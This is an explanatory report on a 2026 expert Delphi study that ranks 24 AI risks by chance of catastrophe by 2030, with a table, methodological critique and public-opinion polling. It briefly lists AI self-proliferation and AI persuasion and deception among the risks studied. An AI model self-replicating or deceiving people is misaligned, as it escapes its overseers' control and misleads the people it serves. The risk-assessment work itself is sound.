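For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

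For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming practical, cost-effective precautions. These were the five risks they rated most severe:

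| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, including self-proliferation | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within this group means little, because the uncertainty ranges overlap. The results support governments' concern about weapons and hacking, but they also support the complaint that the list is too short. Concentration of power was almost as worrying as weapons. Inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) and environmental harm (12 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent with precautions.

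When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. That is about twice the 12.5 per cent expected if they had chosen at random, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks out.

The experts' probabilities deserve less trust than their comparisons. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they did not assess the overall chance and because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, partly because they defined catastrophe much more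 strictly.

The choice of experts may also have raised the numbers. Some volunteered. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20 per cent took part. People who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than others. Nearly four-fifths of the participants came from Europe or North America.

The study's main limitation here is that its categories are too broad to rank the three dangers individually. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines biological weapons, hacking and military robots, while replication shares a category with persuasion and deception. The results therefore can't show whether experts worry more about biological weapons or cyberattacks. The study also didn't cover which risks governments could reduce most cheaply, which matters as much as severity when they decide where to spend money. And the experts answered before Claude Mythos Preview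 and the break-in at Hugging Face, so they might rank the dangers differently now.

### What the public worries about

The public puts present harms first. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely than existential threats, but about equal in impact if they happened. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans in August 2025, 71 per cent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent worried that people would use it to cause political chaos.

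State legislators have passed many laws on chatbots and consumer protection, staying closer to these concerns than the international summits at Bletchley and Seoul did. Public opinion is a good guide to the harms people already experience, but not to rare disasters, which few people have experienced. People who rank job loss first may still support preparing for an epidemic, even if they think one is much less likely.
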